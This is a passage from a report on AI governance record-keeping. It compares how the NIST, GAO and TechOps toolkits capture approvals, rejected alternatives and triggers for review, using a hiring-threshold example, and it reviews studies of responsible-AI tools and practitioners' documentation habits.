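| Event that would reopen the decision | Partial: limits for switching a system off; add triggers for reviewing a single choice | Partial: acceptable drift, and conditions for wider use; add triggers for reviewing a single choice | Partial: monitoring for drift and failures; add the trigger |
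| Updates after deployment | Explicit, with the reason for each change | Explicit, with monitoring results and corrective actions | Explicit, with earlier versions preserved |

All three toolkits handle updates well, but none directly asks for the name of the person who approved a particular choice or the event that would reopen it. NIST comes closest to asking for the event. Besides limits for switching a system off, it suggests checking for unplanned capabilities and revisiting earlier risk management steps if any appear. This would detect a model that had learned to do something new, but not a rise in the interview budget, which is the change most likely to make the chain's threshold unnecessary.

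### The threshold under each toolkit

A careful team could write most of a good decision record by following the Playbook. The business justification would be that managers have time for 260 interviews, and the alternative approach would be 0.60. The team would also have to document why it preferred fewer interviews to more equal pass rates, and note that it accepted the risk of group B passing at two-thirds the rate of group A. It would still need to add that the head of recruitment made the decision on 4 March, and that a larger budget would be a reason to reopen it.

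A hurried team could use the same Playbook and record almost none of this. It might answer only the question about how far the system's metrics are consistent with its goals, and write that they are fully consistent. Both teams could truthfully tell a customer or a regulator that they had used the NIST Playbook.

How much GAO's framework reveals depends largely on whether an auditor applies it. Many of its questions begin "To what extent", and an organisation can simply answer "to a great extent". An auditor who follows the procedures would also ask for the documents and interview data scientists as well as managers. The analyst who preferred 0.60 might then mention the disagreement even though nobody had written it down. An interview can also reveal that a tidy record is false. But the auditor can learn of the disagreement from the analyst only if the analyst still works there and remembers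 the discussion, and an organisation that completes the questions by itself gets no such check.

TechOps has the most detailed sections for recording the numbers. Its model template covers the results of bias tests and techniques for reducing bias, including changes to thresholds. It ends with a "Fairness Impact Statement" on the trade-offs. If the chain had built the scoring tool, the fall in the ratio from 0.85 to 0.67 would belong there.

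The chain, however, bought the tool and chose the threshold as a deployer. Lucaj and colleagues propose that the provider's model team complete the model template, which it would do before knowing which threshold any customer would use. The chain would complete the application template, which covers the system's purpose, risks, deployment and human oversight. It could describe the threshold there, but the prompt about fairness trade-offs is in the model template. A deployer that sets its own threshold would do well to copy that prompt into the application template.

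The repository's edit history records who changed which part of the document, and Lucaj and colleagues recommend it for this purpose. It doesn't establish who approved the threshold, because the person who typed "0.70" may have been a junior analyst carrying out an instruction. An investigator relying on the history could therefore identify the wrong person.

TechOps users had a similar problem. Three of the 15 people Lucaj and colleagues interviewed wanted to know which information was necessary, because they might be unable to describe practices they had not been directly responsible for. A later version of the templates made it clearer who should document each process. This helps get the templates filled in, but the person who documents a choice may still not have made it.

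### Policies about records, and records

Part of the difference between the careful team and the hurried one comes from how NIST words its requests. NIST lists 13 subjects for an organisation's documentation policy to cover. An organisation can follow this suggestion by adopting a rule that teams must record the alternatives they evaluated, even if no team has recorded any yet. NIST also suggests policies for the approval, conditional approval and disapproval of a system's design and deployment. Conditional approval would suit the graduate scheme well, since the head of recruitment approved the 0.70 threshold for one year only. But a reviewer would need to see the approval itself, which is a separate document from the policy, to learn anything about the threshold.

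It makes sense to start with policy, because a data scientist can't decide alone who has authority to accept a risk, and a common rule saves each team from inventing its own form. But an organisation may treat the policy as the finished job, so an assessor should ask for a few completed records along with the policy that requires them.

The Playbook's layout also makes some requests easy to miss. Under each outcome, NIST separates its suggested actions from a list of questions headed "Organizations can document the following". Some of the most useful documentation requests are among the actions, so someone who designs a form from the list would miss them. The actions on residual risk include documenting which risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or barely mitigated. The questions under the same outcome cover roles, maintenance, updates and access to information, but not residual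 risk. The request to document the basis for trade-offs is also among the actions, while the accompanying questions are about engaging stakeholders, letting users test the system and defining the regulatory environment.

A firm that copied only the documentation questions into its form could therefore miss two of the Playbook's best prompts. The form would also be repetitive. The question about the roles, responsibilities and delegated authority of staff appears at least five times in Govern and Manage, and a user could answer it accurately each time without recording who approved 0.70.

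That question comes from GAO, as do several others in the Playbook, some word for word. NIST lists GAO's framework among its resources. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two toolkits is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks. In GAO's framework, each question comes with instructions on which documents an auditor should collect and whom to interview. The Playbook suggests actions but has no matching procedure for checking the answers.

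### The case for general prompts

A serious defence of leaving so much to the user is that a record has to fit its setting. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a system that analyses job applications and one that inspects car bodies for faults. Both should be trustworthy, but the criteria have little in common. A compulsory field for selection rates by sex would suit the first system but be meaningless for the second. For the tumour-detection program, the important comparison might be between hospitals that use different scanners.

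Organisations differ, as systems do. NIST describes separate teams being responsible for development, risk management and auditing, but acknowledges that this may be impractical for smaller organisations. A form that required a signature from each team would be useless to a firm with ten employees, because the same person would probably sign for all three.

GAO lets managers decide how much documentation they need, based on the complexity of the operation and the risk of the system. Lucaj and colleagues provide far more detailed templates, but they also tell users to adapt them. They admit that thorough documentation takes time and that organisations may not be able to keep it up.

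In the researchers' interviews, five participants found TechOps easier to follow technically than other templates, such as datasheets, whose questions they considered more abstract. All five were among the seven who worried that templates covering the whole AI process would overwhelm someone responsible for a single task. Specific prompts apparently made it clearer what to write but also made the form longer. Eight participants worried about entering the same information in several templates, so the researchers marked in colour the parts of the application template that users should take from the other two.

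The researchers interviewed the people who had designed the templates, and found some of them through other participants. Nobody compared the records people produced with general prompts to those they produced with specific ones, so the interviews can identify complaints but can't show which kind of prompt leads to better records.

Relying on general prompts alone has a drawback, because people who do not know what is relevant benefit less from the freedom to choose among prompts. Thirteen of the 15 participants, all except two legal researchers, did not know what documentation the AI Act requires. Some developers also saw no need to record hyperparameters, the settings that a team fixes before training a model, so Lucaj and colleagues had to explain the need with examples. In one, a lender tunes a loan model only for its overall ability to separate good borrowers from bad ones, and the model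 then approves fewer people from marginalised groups whose profiles resemble those of people rejected in the past.

The advice on trade secrets shows how adaptation can go wrong. Some users wanted to know how to document a model without giving away intellectual property. Lucaj and colleagues suggest describing its type and architecture but leaving out business-critical details such as fine-tuning strategies or optimisation methods. This is sensible for a document that customers will read, but a provider that did the same in the file it keeps for the authorities might omit choices that explain why the system treats some applicants worse. The Act already requires authorities to keep that file confidential, so the provider could meet both needs by keeping a fuller internal version and giving customers a shorter one.

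### Gaps that context does not excuse

The right fairness measure, the size of a tolerable error and the amount of drift that should worry an engineer all depend on the system, so a toolkit has good reason not to prescribe them, though it can still require people to record what they chose. In every setting somebody approves the choice, whether a committee or the owner of a very small firm, and a hospital or a supermarket could equally record the approver's name and role and the date. Context therefore does not excuse any of the three toolkits for the gap in what it asks about approval.

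Each toolkit could also include a question about what event would reopen a decision, though none could list these events in advance. For the graduate scheme, the event might be a new model version or a larger interview budget, and for the tumour program, a new type of scanner. Without this question, a temporary choice easily becomes permanent because nobody is responsible for noticing when the reason for it no longer applies.

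Prompts for rejected alternatives need slightly more care, because some choices have no serious rival and a compulsory field would lead teams to invent one. A prompt can allow for this by accepting "none considered" as an answer. A reviewer who reads that answer knows that the team never looked at 0.60. Without the prompt, she could not tell whether the team had considered no alternatives or had left them out of the record. TechOps is weakest on this point. It has a place for unsuitable uses of a model, but a use that the provider warns against is different from a design that the team rejected.

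NIST's general toolkit includes an explicit prompt about residual risk. The prompt would work for almost any system, and GAO and TechOps could adopt it without becoming less flexible. GAO's question about how far an organisation has defined its risk tolerance for using the system is a poor substitute. The chain could declare a "low tolerance for discrimination" by its scoring tool and still accept a ratio of 0.67, and a reader couldn't tell that from the declaration.

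Longer forms take more time to complete, and people may fill the extra fields with empty phrases, though that can happen with any form. The added time is a good reason to limit the fields to choices that matter. GAO mentions a company, described in Singapore's earlier Model AI Governance Framework, that scores each AI project for risk at the outset. High-risk projects go to a governance council for review, while low-risk ones proceed directly to model development. An organisation could sort its decisions in the same way and keep the full set of questions for the riskiest.

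GAO's own reasoning also supports asking for more in such cases. If documentation should increase with risk, the argument for user discretion is weakest for high-risk AI. A voluntary toolkit for every kind of system may reasonably let a team that sorts holiday photos skip the question of who approved what. A hospital or recruiter that adopts the same toolkit should make that question compulsory. It should also list the prompts it skips, with a reason for each. Otherwise, a customer who learns that a provider "follows NIST" can't tell how many of the prompts the provider answered.

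## What reviews of many toolkits found missing

Five toolkits are too few to show what help an organisation could find by searching more widely. Several groups of researchers have collected dozens or hundreds of tools and sorted them by the stage they address, the people they are for, or the evidence that they work. The collections include more than record-keeping templates, such as software that measures bias. These other tools are still relevant to records, because running a bias test gives a team a result to file. If a team has no tool for a decision, it has to think of recording it unprompted.

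### Many tools for building a model, few for deciding whether to build it

Kuehnert and colleagues made the most detailed count of tools by stage. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus, a database of academic papers, for combinations of terms such as "responsible AI auditing" and took the top 100 results for each. After adding the tools from five earlier reviews, they kept 226 that came with a concrete method and a clear statement of the role or stage they addressed. Two researchers labelled a small subset separately and agreed closely (0.883 for stages and 0.824 for roles, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

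Their percentages cover the 82 tools whose creators reported some kind of validation. The tool counts in the table are calculated from those percentages. One tool can address several stages.

| Stage | Validated tools addressing it | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | 14 | 17.1% |
| Problem formulation | 27 | 32.9% |
| Data collection | 41 | 50.0% |
| Data processing | 44 | 53.7% |
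| Statistical modelling | 49 | 59.8% |
| Testing | 39 | 47.6% |
| Validation | 42 | 51.2% |
| Deployment | 19 | 23.2% |
| Monitoring | 22 | 26.8% |

At the value proposition stage, the supermarket chain would ask whether to rank applicants by machine or hire two more recruiters. It would find 14 validated tools that address this question, compared with 49 for fitting the model.

The shortage at deployment matters because a well-tested model can still lead to inconsistent decisions. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a study of a child abuse hotline in which staff given the same algorithmic output made different decisions.

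Only three validated tools cover both the value proposition and monitoring. Two of them, GAO's framework and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, cover all nine stages. An organisation needs records of both the value proposition and monitoring to check, three years on, whether the ranking tool still does better than the two recruiters would have done.

The method may exaggerate the early gap somewhat. Kuehnert and colleagues left out high-level guidance, and advice on whether to build a system is often high-level. They also classified each tool by the stage it addresses, even if people use it at another. For instance, model cards address statistical modelling, but a manager may read one when deciding whether to launch.

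Reviews from 2026 support the finding about early stages but complicate the one about late stages. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the OECD's public catalogue as of 17 July 2025. The catalogue contained 938 tools, including 24 trust marks, schemes that label an AI system trustworthy if it meets certain criteria. The marks most often addressed validation and monitoring, and much less often planning, design and data collection. This result covers only the 24 marks, and the researchers used the OECD's labels without checking them.

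*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how engineers put responsible AI into practice in working systems. Added up across the review's themes, the studies address deployment 34 times and monitoring 30 times, compared with 23 for model training and one for data labelling. The main search favoured late stages, which may explain why these counts look like the reverse of Kuehnert's result. That search supplied 29 of the 44 studies, and each had to match a term such as "monitoring", "audit trail" or "logging". The two screeners also agreed poorly on which full papers to include (0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review still shows that engineers now have a fair number of designs for monitoring systems in use.

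It can reveal little about the decision to build a model, because its list of stages begins with the model's requirements, which come after that decision.

*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) similarly finds general frameworks more specific about deployment than about data governance and early model training. It notes that NIST's framework covers every stage, but only as voluntary guidance.

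Commercial software does little to fill the early gap. Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) compared ten governance platforms in *PASTA* before presenting their own tool, so they had some interest in finding gaps. Three of the platforms check compliance by scanning code or system data, which works only once a system exists. Four others use a separate questionnaire for each regulation. All ten keep a register of AI systems, with common fields such as name, purpose, owner, data sources and deployment status. Such a register would show that the chain has a ranking tool and who is responsible for it. *PASTA* lists no field for why the chain wanted the tool, though individual products may have more fields.

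### Tools for developers, decisions for managers

Coverage is even more uneven across roles than across stages. Of the validated tools in Kuehnert's review, 78.0% address developers and 53.7% address designers, a group that includes product managers and compliance experts. Only 18.3% address the leaders who set an organisation's goals, 11.0% address the end-users who work with a system's output, and 9.8% address the communities the system affects.

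Only one validated tool, Microsoft's Community Jury, helps affected communities take part in the decision to build a system, and none helps end-users do so. Most tools these communities can use are for later stages, such as a browser extension that tells people who may be targeting them with political advertisements. A job applicant with a similar tool might discover a problem, but only after the chain had started rejecting people.

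Researchers had noticed the technical emphasis before. For *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) searched the web in 2021 as a practitioner would. They found 57 candidate AI ethics toolkits and chose 27 to read closely, aiming for variety rather than a representative sample. Technology companies had produced 16 of the 27.

Most of the 27 toolkits treated ethics as technical work for individual data scientists and engineers, even when their own documentation described fairness as partly a social problem. Many recommended consulting people outside the company but gave little guidance on how to find them or how much influence to give them. A set of cards from the design firm IDEO encourages any team member to raise a "Pause flag" if something seems wrong. Wong and colleagues point out that this advice assumes workers have the power to make a pause happen. Only one toolkit,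 Design Ethically, offered resources for workplace organising.

Several toolkits assume that discussion will bring the team into agreement, and a form based on that assumption may have no place to record overruled objections. At the supermarket chain, a discussion guide might prompt the analyst who preferred a threshold of 0.60 to speak up. A reviewer would still need a record of who heard the objection, who rejected it and why to learn what happened next.

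Leaders may be less neglected than Kuehnert's figures suggest. Papademas and colleagues found that business leaders were among the most common intended users of trust marks, along with data scientists and developers. But the skills most often listed for using the marks include programming and data management, which a board member may well lack. Nirujan and colleagues found relatively little attention to human oversight in the 44 studies they reviewed, and few of the studies offered a concrete way to assign responsibility.

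Outside auditors have a different shortage. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 tools for AI audits by September 2023 and interviewed 35 people who build such tools or carry out audits. They placed 184 tools under setting and managing standards, including 75 statements of principles, and 116 under analysing performance. Another 43 help people discover harms, 13 support advocacy, 12 give auditors access to a company's data or models, and two help communicate the results. (A table in the paper gives slightly higher figures for most of these groups.)

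The auditors said companies often withheld, or only partly disclosed, details such as where data came from, which model version was running and how the company justified its design. A decision record would contain much of this, but better internal templates would not help an auditor get hold of it. Ojewale and colleagues found few tools that help auditors obtain such information.

### Little evidence that the tools work

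Kuehnert and colleagues found evidence of validation for 82 of the 226 tools, or about 36%. (They give 151 as the number without validation, but the percentage they report for that group, 63.7%, corresponds to 144.) Their standard for validation was low, since they accepted a test of the code or a made-up case study as well as a pilot in a real organisation. Model cards met it with two hypothetical examples.

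The 36% therefore doesn't measure how many tools work. Many of the 82 may be ineffective. "Unvalidated" means only that a tool's own documentation mentions no validation, so some of the other tools may be good, and other researchers may have published tests of them later. Kuehnert and colleagues think a busy organisation is unlikely to look for those tests, so it would choose a tool without knowing whether it helps.

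*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) found that evaluations had concentrated on whether people could use a tool rather than on whether it changed their work or its results. For example, a usability test of a form for recording thresholds might show that recruiters can complete it in five minutes, but not whether completing it led any of them to choose a different threshold.

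An official source does not guarantee quality either. In *Risky Analysis*, a World Privacy Forum report, Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined more than 30 items, mostly from governments and international bodies, and classed 18 as governance tools in the full sense. Seven of the 18 mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that researchers have criticised. These were SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output, and the application of the American four-fifths rule to AI in ways that were never intended.

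The figure of seven looks worse than it is because it counts mere mentions. An Indian government document, for instance, refers to SHAP and LIME only briefly. The use of the four-fifths rule is more troubling, because only one of the 18 tools named it, while others pointed users to branded fairness software based on it. A bank could run such software on its loan decisions and record a pass without realising that the cut-off came from US employment guidelines.

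Kaye and Dixon also describe a self-assessment from the government of Dubai that turns yes-or-no answers into scores for fairness, accountability and transparency. In the version they reviewed, nobody audited the answers. Such a score could look more reliable in a file than a paragraph of reasons, even though it relies entirely on the word of the person who filled in the form.

The gap remains in newer work. Nirujan and colleagues found many prototypes and controlled experiments but few tests of long-term use in production systems.

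### Whether to build, launch or stop

The decisions to build, launch and stop a system determine whether people are exposed to it. If the supermarket chain hires two more recruiters instead of using a ranking tool, no tool can reject applicants. If it withdraws a faulty tool in May, the tool can't misjudge people who apply in June. Choosing a better model usually has a smaller effect, because the tool still judges every applicant, even if it misjudges fewer of them.

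The shortage of tools for the decision to build is fairly well established. A likely reason is that bias and accuracy are easier to measure than whether a project is worth doing, and software developers tend to build tools for things they can measure. Kuehnert and colleagues add that organisations often treat ethics as something to deal with later.

A tool can record the information used to decide whether to launch or stop a system without recording the decision itself. Nirujan and colleagues describe automated gates that block a new model version if it misses a required safety threshold, and a monitoring system for phishing detection that detected drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. Tools like these produce excellent logs, but somebody chose the gate's threshold, and after an alarm somebody has to decide whether to retrain the model, withdraw it or carry on. Nirujan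 and colleagues conclude that current designs rarely connect such signals to human accountability. The chain's file could show that an alarm went off on 3 May and that the tool ran until August, but not who let it continue.

Organisations have other ways to record their largest decisions. A company that spends money on software normally has a business case, a contract and perhaps a board minute. Kuehnert and colleagues counted only tools made for responsible AI, so they would not have counted a standard business case form. Some decisions that lack a responsible AI tool may therefore still be recorded.

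Ordinary business records have gaps too. A minute that reads "approved purchase of recruitment software" gives the date and the body that decided, which some AI toolkits do not ask for. It probably does not record whether anyone considered the effect on applicants or what result would make the board reconsider. Adding those points would take a page at most. Papademas and colleagues recommend that future schemes require teams to document how ethical considerations influenced their design decisions, as well as how they evaluated the finished model.

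### What a count of tools cannot measure

The percentages show where tool-makers have put their effort, which is not the same as where organisations lack help. Fourteen tools for deciding whether to build may be enough, since an organisation might need only one good form for that decision. Modelling may call for different software for different kinds of data, so the difference between 14 and 49 could reflect the variety of the work. Kuehnert and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding tools designed for a single type of model, but they could not remove it.

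A count of tools also does not show how many people use each one. Popularity on a site such as GitHub, where programmers share code, is a poor measure of how much a tool is used for audits. One of the most popular tools in Ojewale's collection was Selenium, a general program for controlling a web browser, which most of its users probably never use for an audit.

Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 audit practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues. It found that 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, a library of bias tests, while only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. Among those auditors, use was skewed towards narrow technical tools at least as strongly as the supply was.

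That survey is several years old, and practice has changed since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that companies increasingly use fairness software, model cards and checklists, and that some adapt broad frameworks such as NIST's to their own procedures. This weakens any claim that organisations have only narrow tools. Some of the most widely adopted tools are also among the broadest, so a simple count of tools may understate the help people have with early and late decisions.

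Greater use of the tools does not show that they are effective. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 were based on interviews and 28 used surveys, but only two included controlled experiments. More than 120 reported that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. A company can adopt a framework that covers every stage and still not give its staff time to complete the parts about whether to go ahead.

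The sceptic's objection applies less to the finding about organisational power, because that finding doesn't depend on a count. Wong and colleagues looked for signs of use, such as a high place in search results or activity among a toolkit's contributors, and dropped seven candidates that seemed to be little used. Practitioners were therefore likely to come across the toolkits that remained, at least in 2021, but these still gave little help to an employee whose manager wanted to launch anyway.

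Researchers would have to compare the files of similar organisations with and without a broad framework to find out whether the shortage of tools leads to worse records. They would need to check whether the files give the reasons for decisions to build, launch or stop a system. These reviews classified tools and publications, so they don't show how often those reasons are missing.

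## What practitioners say about keeping records

An organisation with a good template can still keep poor records. To find out why, researchers have asked the people who build and use AI systems what they record, what they leave out and what makes record-keeping difficult.

### A survey of 100 practitioners

Chappidi and colleagues recruited 400 working people with experience in software development through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They gave the full survey to those who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems, and stopped once they had 100 responses. The respondents came from 21 countries and included developers, consultants and data analysts. Most had five years' experience or less. The term "algorithmic systems" covers more than AI, and the researchers did not limit the survey to high-risk uses.

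Of the 100 respondents, 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 47% said it also kept records by hand.

| Why the organisation keeps records | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| To monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| To check that the system works and find faults | 65% |
| To provide support | 53% |
| To check that people use the system appropriately | 51% |
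| To monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| To comply with laws and regulations | 31% |

Most of these purposes serve the organisation itself, which may be why only 15% of respondents thought their organisation was failing to record something it should or would like to. An engineer who needs an error log for a repair soon notices if it is missing, but she has less reason to notice that nobody recorded why a threshold was chosen. The person who needs that explanation is usually an outsider, and only 11% of respondents said outside organisations had queried or challenged their records.

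In optional comments about what their organisations recorded while building a system, nine people mentioned its design and one mentioned the sources of its data. Few people commented, so these counts don't measure how many organisations keep each kind of record. They do suggest that a firm with extensive automatic records may still have few records of how people made their choices.

Of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the changes positive. One respondent said that employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". But 23% of respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping.

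One respondent described employees who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. An auditor who looked only at the data on the day of the audit would have found nothing wrong. Software that kept every earlier version, with the date and the user's name, could have exposed both sets of changes.

The survey can show that such things happen, if respondents told the truth, but not how common they are. Respondents had chosen to join a paid survey site and then to answer, so the margin of error for a random sample (roughly 15% to 31% for a result of 23% among 100 people) means little here. Evasion could be more common than they reported, since people hide it from colleagues. Respondents may also have been franker than they would have been in a survey run by their employer. The researchers required software experience, which probably excluded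 most recruiters, loan officers and doctors, whose use of AI many of the records are supposed to document.

### How recording changes the work

Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" for the way an organisation reshapes its work so that it can be recorded for accountability, and for the side effects of doing so. They adapted the idea from Philip Agre, who argued in 1993 that computers can track human activity only after someone has reorganised it into pieces they can register.

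Suppose the supermarket chain wants to know why recruiters overrule its ranking tool. In the first phase, analysis, managers break the recruiters' work into units such as opening a file, accepting a rank and overruling it. In articulation, they decide how the units fit together, for example that a recruiter who overrules the tool must pick one of six reasons from a menu. In imposition, head office tells recruiters to work this way, and the software won't open the next file until they have picked a reason. In instrumentation, the system collects the data and the recruiters adapt to it, learning that accepting a rank takes one click and overruling it takes four. In elaboration, managers analyse the results, combine them with other data and perhaps revise the menu.

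By this stage, the log may no longer describe the work the managers wanted to record. A recruiter in a hurry may overrule the tool less often, or pick the first reason on the menu every time. Keeping the log would then have weakened the human oversight it was meant to document. If the menu lacks the real reason, even a conscientious recruiter would have to enter a false one.

Chappidi and colleagues illustrate the same process with office attendance. Some employers count how often staff tap their cards at the entrance, and some staff respond by tapping in and leaving soon after, a practice known as "coffee badging". Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours, which requires recording when people leave as well as when they arrive.

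The survey supports parts of this account. 22% of respondents said employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping was introduced, often by taking more care over customer details or administrative work. But the researchers used the five phases to interpret answers given at one point in time and did not follow any organisation through them, so the survey does not establish that one phase led to the next.

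### Records that monitor the staff

Using records to monitor staff is a particular problem for human oversight, because a manager can use the same review times that can reveal approvals given without reading to see how fast each recruiter works. One respondent mentioned an "Orwellian feeling", and others described employees becoming less active, less focused or depressed.

Chappidi and colleagues accept that close monitoring may be justified in high-stakes work such as flying. They are more concerned about people in low-paid or insecure jobs, and suggest that organisations restrict the use of accountability records for watching workers. They also suggest checking regularly that the recorded categories still describe the work properly. They give no evidence from an organisation that has tried either proposal.

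If a recruiter expects her overrides to count in her annual appraisal, she will probably write her reasons with her manager in mind, which could also lower the quality of the records. The supermarket chain could give line managers only team totals and let a separate oversight group see individual entries. She could then write honestly at less risk, but the chain would be slower to deal with a recruiter who was approving everything without reading it.

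### Why people write so little

For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to document data they had recently worked with by answering the questions from datasheets for datasets, and interviewed them before and after. The interviews took place in the summer of 2020, so the tools they describe are old, but the motives are probably familiar to anyone who has filled in a form at work.

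Only one of the 11 completed datasheets that the researchers analysed had detailed answers throughout. Its writer spent five or six hours on it, mostly noting where the information was already documented. Other participants gave one-line answers, left questions blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one participant asked someone else to confirm an answer. When asked whether there were tasks for which the data should not be used, five answered with some version of "no".

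One participant explained the lack of incentive: "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork". The exercise was voluntary, and the researchers gave participants all the questions at once in a Word document, although the creators of datasheets advise adapting the questions and building them into existing tools. The short answers are therefore not a fair basis for judging datasheets, but they do show what a firm can expect if it sends out a long form without giving people time to complete it.

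Participants also wrote mainly for themselves. They often left terms unexplained, and most judged a question by whether its answer would help their own team. One team learned to think about readers after someone developed a model on data whose origin nobody had documented. The team then created a form for recording where data came from. In high-risk AI, the person harmed by a missing record is often a rejected applicant or a patient, who is outside the team and can't improve its form.

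Several participants considered the code the best documentation of a dataset, because it stays up to date and shows exactly what the team did to the data. This is sensible for an engineer who wants to repeat the work, but code that removes applicants with a two-year gap in their CVs usually doesn't include the reason for removing them. Participants knew that this knowledge is lost when people leave, and one described trying to get as much information as possible from a colleague who was about to retire.

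*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners in 28 organisations that found documentation to be one of the biggest challenges in building and deploying machine learning. Winecoff and Bogen, who review many of these studies, add that people short of time copy text from other systems' documentation, even when it doesn't fit. People who put off writing documentation also forget details and are prone to errors when they reconstruct them later.

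### What developers think of the AI Act's records

A legal duty gives firms more reason to keep records, but it may not convince their staff that the records are worth keeping. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied eight staff at a start-up that makes AI products for training and support in industry. None of its products was high-risk, but its managers had decided to prepare for the AI Act anyway. In November 2025 the staff spent 90 minutes discussing 14 requirements drawn from the Act and charting the resulting plans by impact and effort.

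The developers welcomed logging. Customers had often described errors incompletely, and with a log, one engineer said, "we can trace exactly what happened". The developers were far less keen on technical documentation. They called its value beyond compliance "negligible" and worried about the effort of keeping it up to date. They also rated formal risk management as low impact and high effort. In general, they valued requirements that helped users or themselves, and regarded those that mainly served auditors and regulators as paperwork.

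Under the AI Act, however, the reasons for design choices belong in the technical documentation, not in the log that the developers wanted. For the technical documentation, they planned to draw diagrams of the system's architecture, gather existing documents, put someone in charge and decide how to maintain the file. These steps are useful, but none specifically involves writing down reasons.

The evidence comes from one small firm, already certified to two international management standards, where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. Colleagues may have been politer about the requirements with Jarvers than they would have been with a stranger. A less willing firm might well put even less effort into the parts it considers paperwork.

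A survey of 15 respondents, *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), suggests that many firms have made little progress on either logs or documentation. Respondents considered the AI Act highly important, but most of their organisations were still at an early stage of preparation and relied on manual checklists. Only a few had fully implemented their policies and continuously monitored them. About half (47%) reported spending less than ten hours a month on obligations under laws such as the AI Act and the GDPR. The sample is too small to represent European businesses, and some firms may reasonably have been waiting for the standards that the Act relies on.

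### Discussions without follow-up

Some toolkits are designed for people to talk before they write. For *Brokering Ethics* (2025), Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl interviewed 22 people who had used the Data Ethics Canvas, a single page of questions published by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. (The Canvas is separate from the Data Ethics Framework, which the UK government has recommended to public servants since 2018.) Users liked the Canvas because it was short and introduced the subject to people without specialist knowledge. Most used it in groups, often in workshops, to agree on a project's risks.

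People who ran the workshops often didn't know whether anyone had acted on the results afterwards, and nobody described a formal evaluation of whether the Canvas had led to change. Several considered sessions of one to three hours too short for a proper assessment. Good results depended heavily on individuals who adapted the questions to the project and had enough authority to get something done.

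The Canvas includes a question about follow-up: "How will data ethics issues be monitored, discussed and actioned?" But participants in a workshop at the supermarket chain might agree that unequal selection rates are a concern and then take no further action, because nobody recorded who would deal with the problem or by when.

Some interviewees did say that the Canvas had led their teams to abandon projects that looked too risky, add items to a risk register or keep a written list of problems to consult during later decisions. These interviewees mostly championed the Canvas in their organisations, and seven of them worked for the Open Data Institute, where two of the researchers work part-time. Their interest in the Canvas could have led them to overstate its benefits, but it is unlikely to have made them exaggerate the lack of follow-up.

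### Why reasons go out of date first

Practitioners often ask for more automation, which works well for many parts of a file. Software can read a dataset's size, a model's settings and the code libraries in use directly from the system, and update the file when they change. A language model could draft a plausible reason for rejecting a method, but that wouldn't show that anyone on the team had rejected it for that reason.

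Winecoff and Bogen say that the reasons behind design choices are often crucial for judging possible harm and holding people to account, but that people have to write them by hand. They conclude that if an organisation gives documentation a low priority, the parts of it that matter most for managing risk may be the most likely to go out of date.

Partial automation could even hide the problem. Suppose the supermarket chain installs a new version of its scoring model and raises its budget from 260 interviews to 400. Software updates the version number and pass rates in the file, but not the sentence explaining that a threshold of 0.70 keeps the number of interviews within budget. Because the file has a new date, a reader may assume that somebody has confirmed the reason too.

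This argument applies most strongly to documents that people keep revising. A dated decision record stays true when circumstances change, because the head of recruitment did choose 0.70 in March to save interviews. But it stops being a good reason to use 0.70 now. The chain could keep the old record unchanged and have software request a new decision whenever the model version or the budget changes. Somebody would still have to think about each request, and a manager who gets too many will start clicking "no change" without considering them.

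More automation would remove some of the benefit of writing the documentation, which is why "Datasheets for Datasets" deliberately leaves the answers to people. Several practitioners in the study by Heger and colleagues said that writing documentation had made them think, although participants generally wanted as much of it automated as possible. It would be reasonable to let software fill in the facts it can measure and to spend the time saved on the few questions that need a person.

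### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most common proposal is to put documentation into the tools people already use. Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 practitioners because organisations had proposed many standard forms but it was unclear how to fit them into daily work. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* proposes nudging data scientists to think about the contents of a model card while they develop the model, before they forget the answers. Some evidence supports this approach. Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners who had to document their work in a separate tool made more errors and noted fewer ethical considerations than those whose documentation method was well integrated with their usual tools.

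To address some of the faults they saw in the datasheets, Heger and colleagues recommend that forms state how much detail they require and remind writers that readers may not know the data. They also want clearer guidance on how features of a dataset can lead to harm, because participants rarely made that connection without prompting. The study did not test whether a revised form would prevent these faults.

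Involving developers in deciding how to meet a requirement seems to improve their attitude to it. After the workshop at the start-up, one participant said governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil". Seven of the eight participants still agreed that it competed with product improvements for time and resources. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed the resulting work for eight weeks, which is too short to tell whether the better attitude would last through a busy year. They did not compare the quality of the firm's records before and after.

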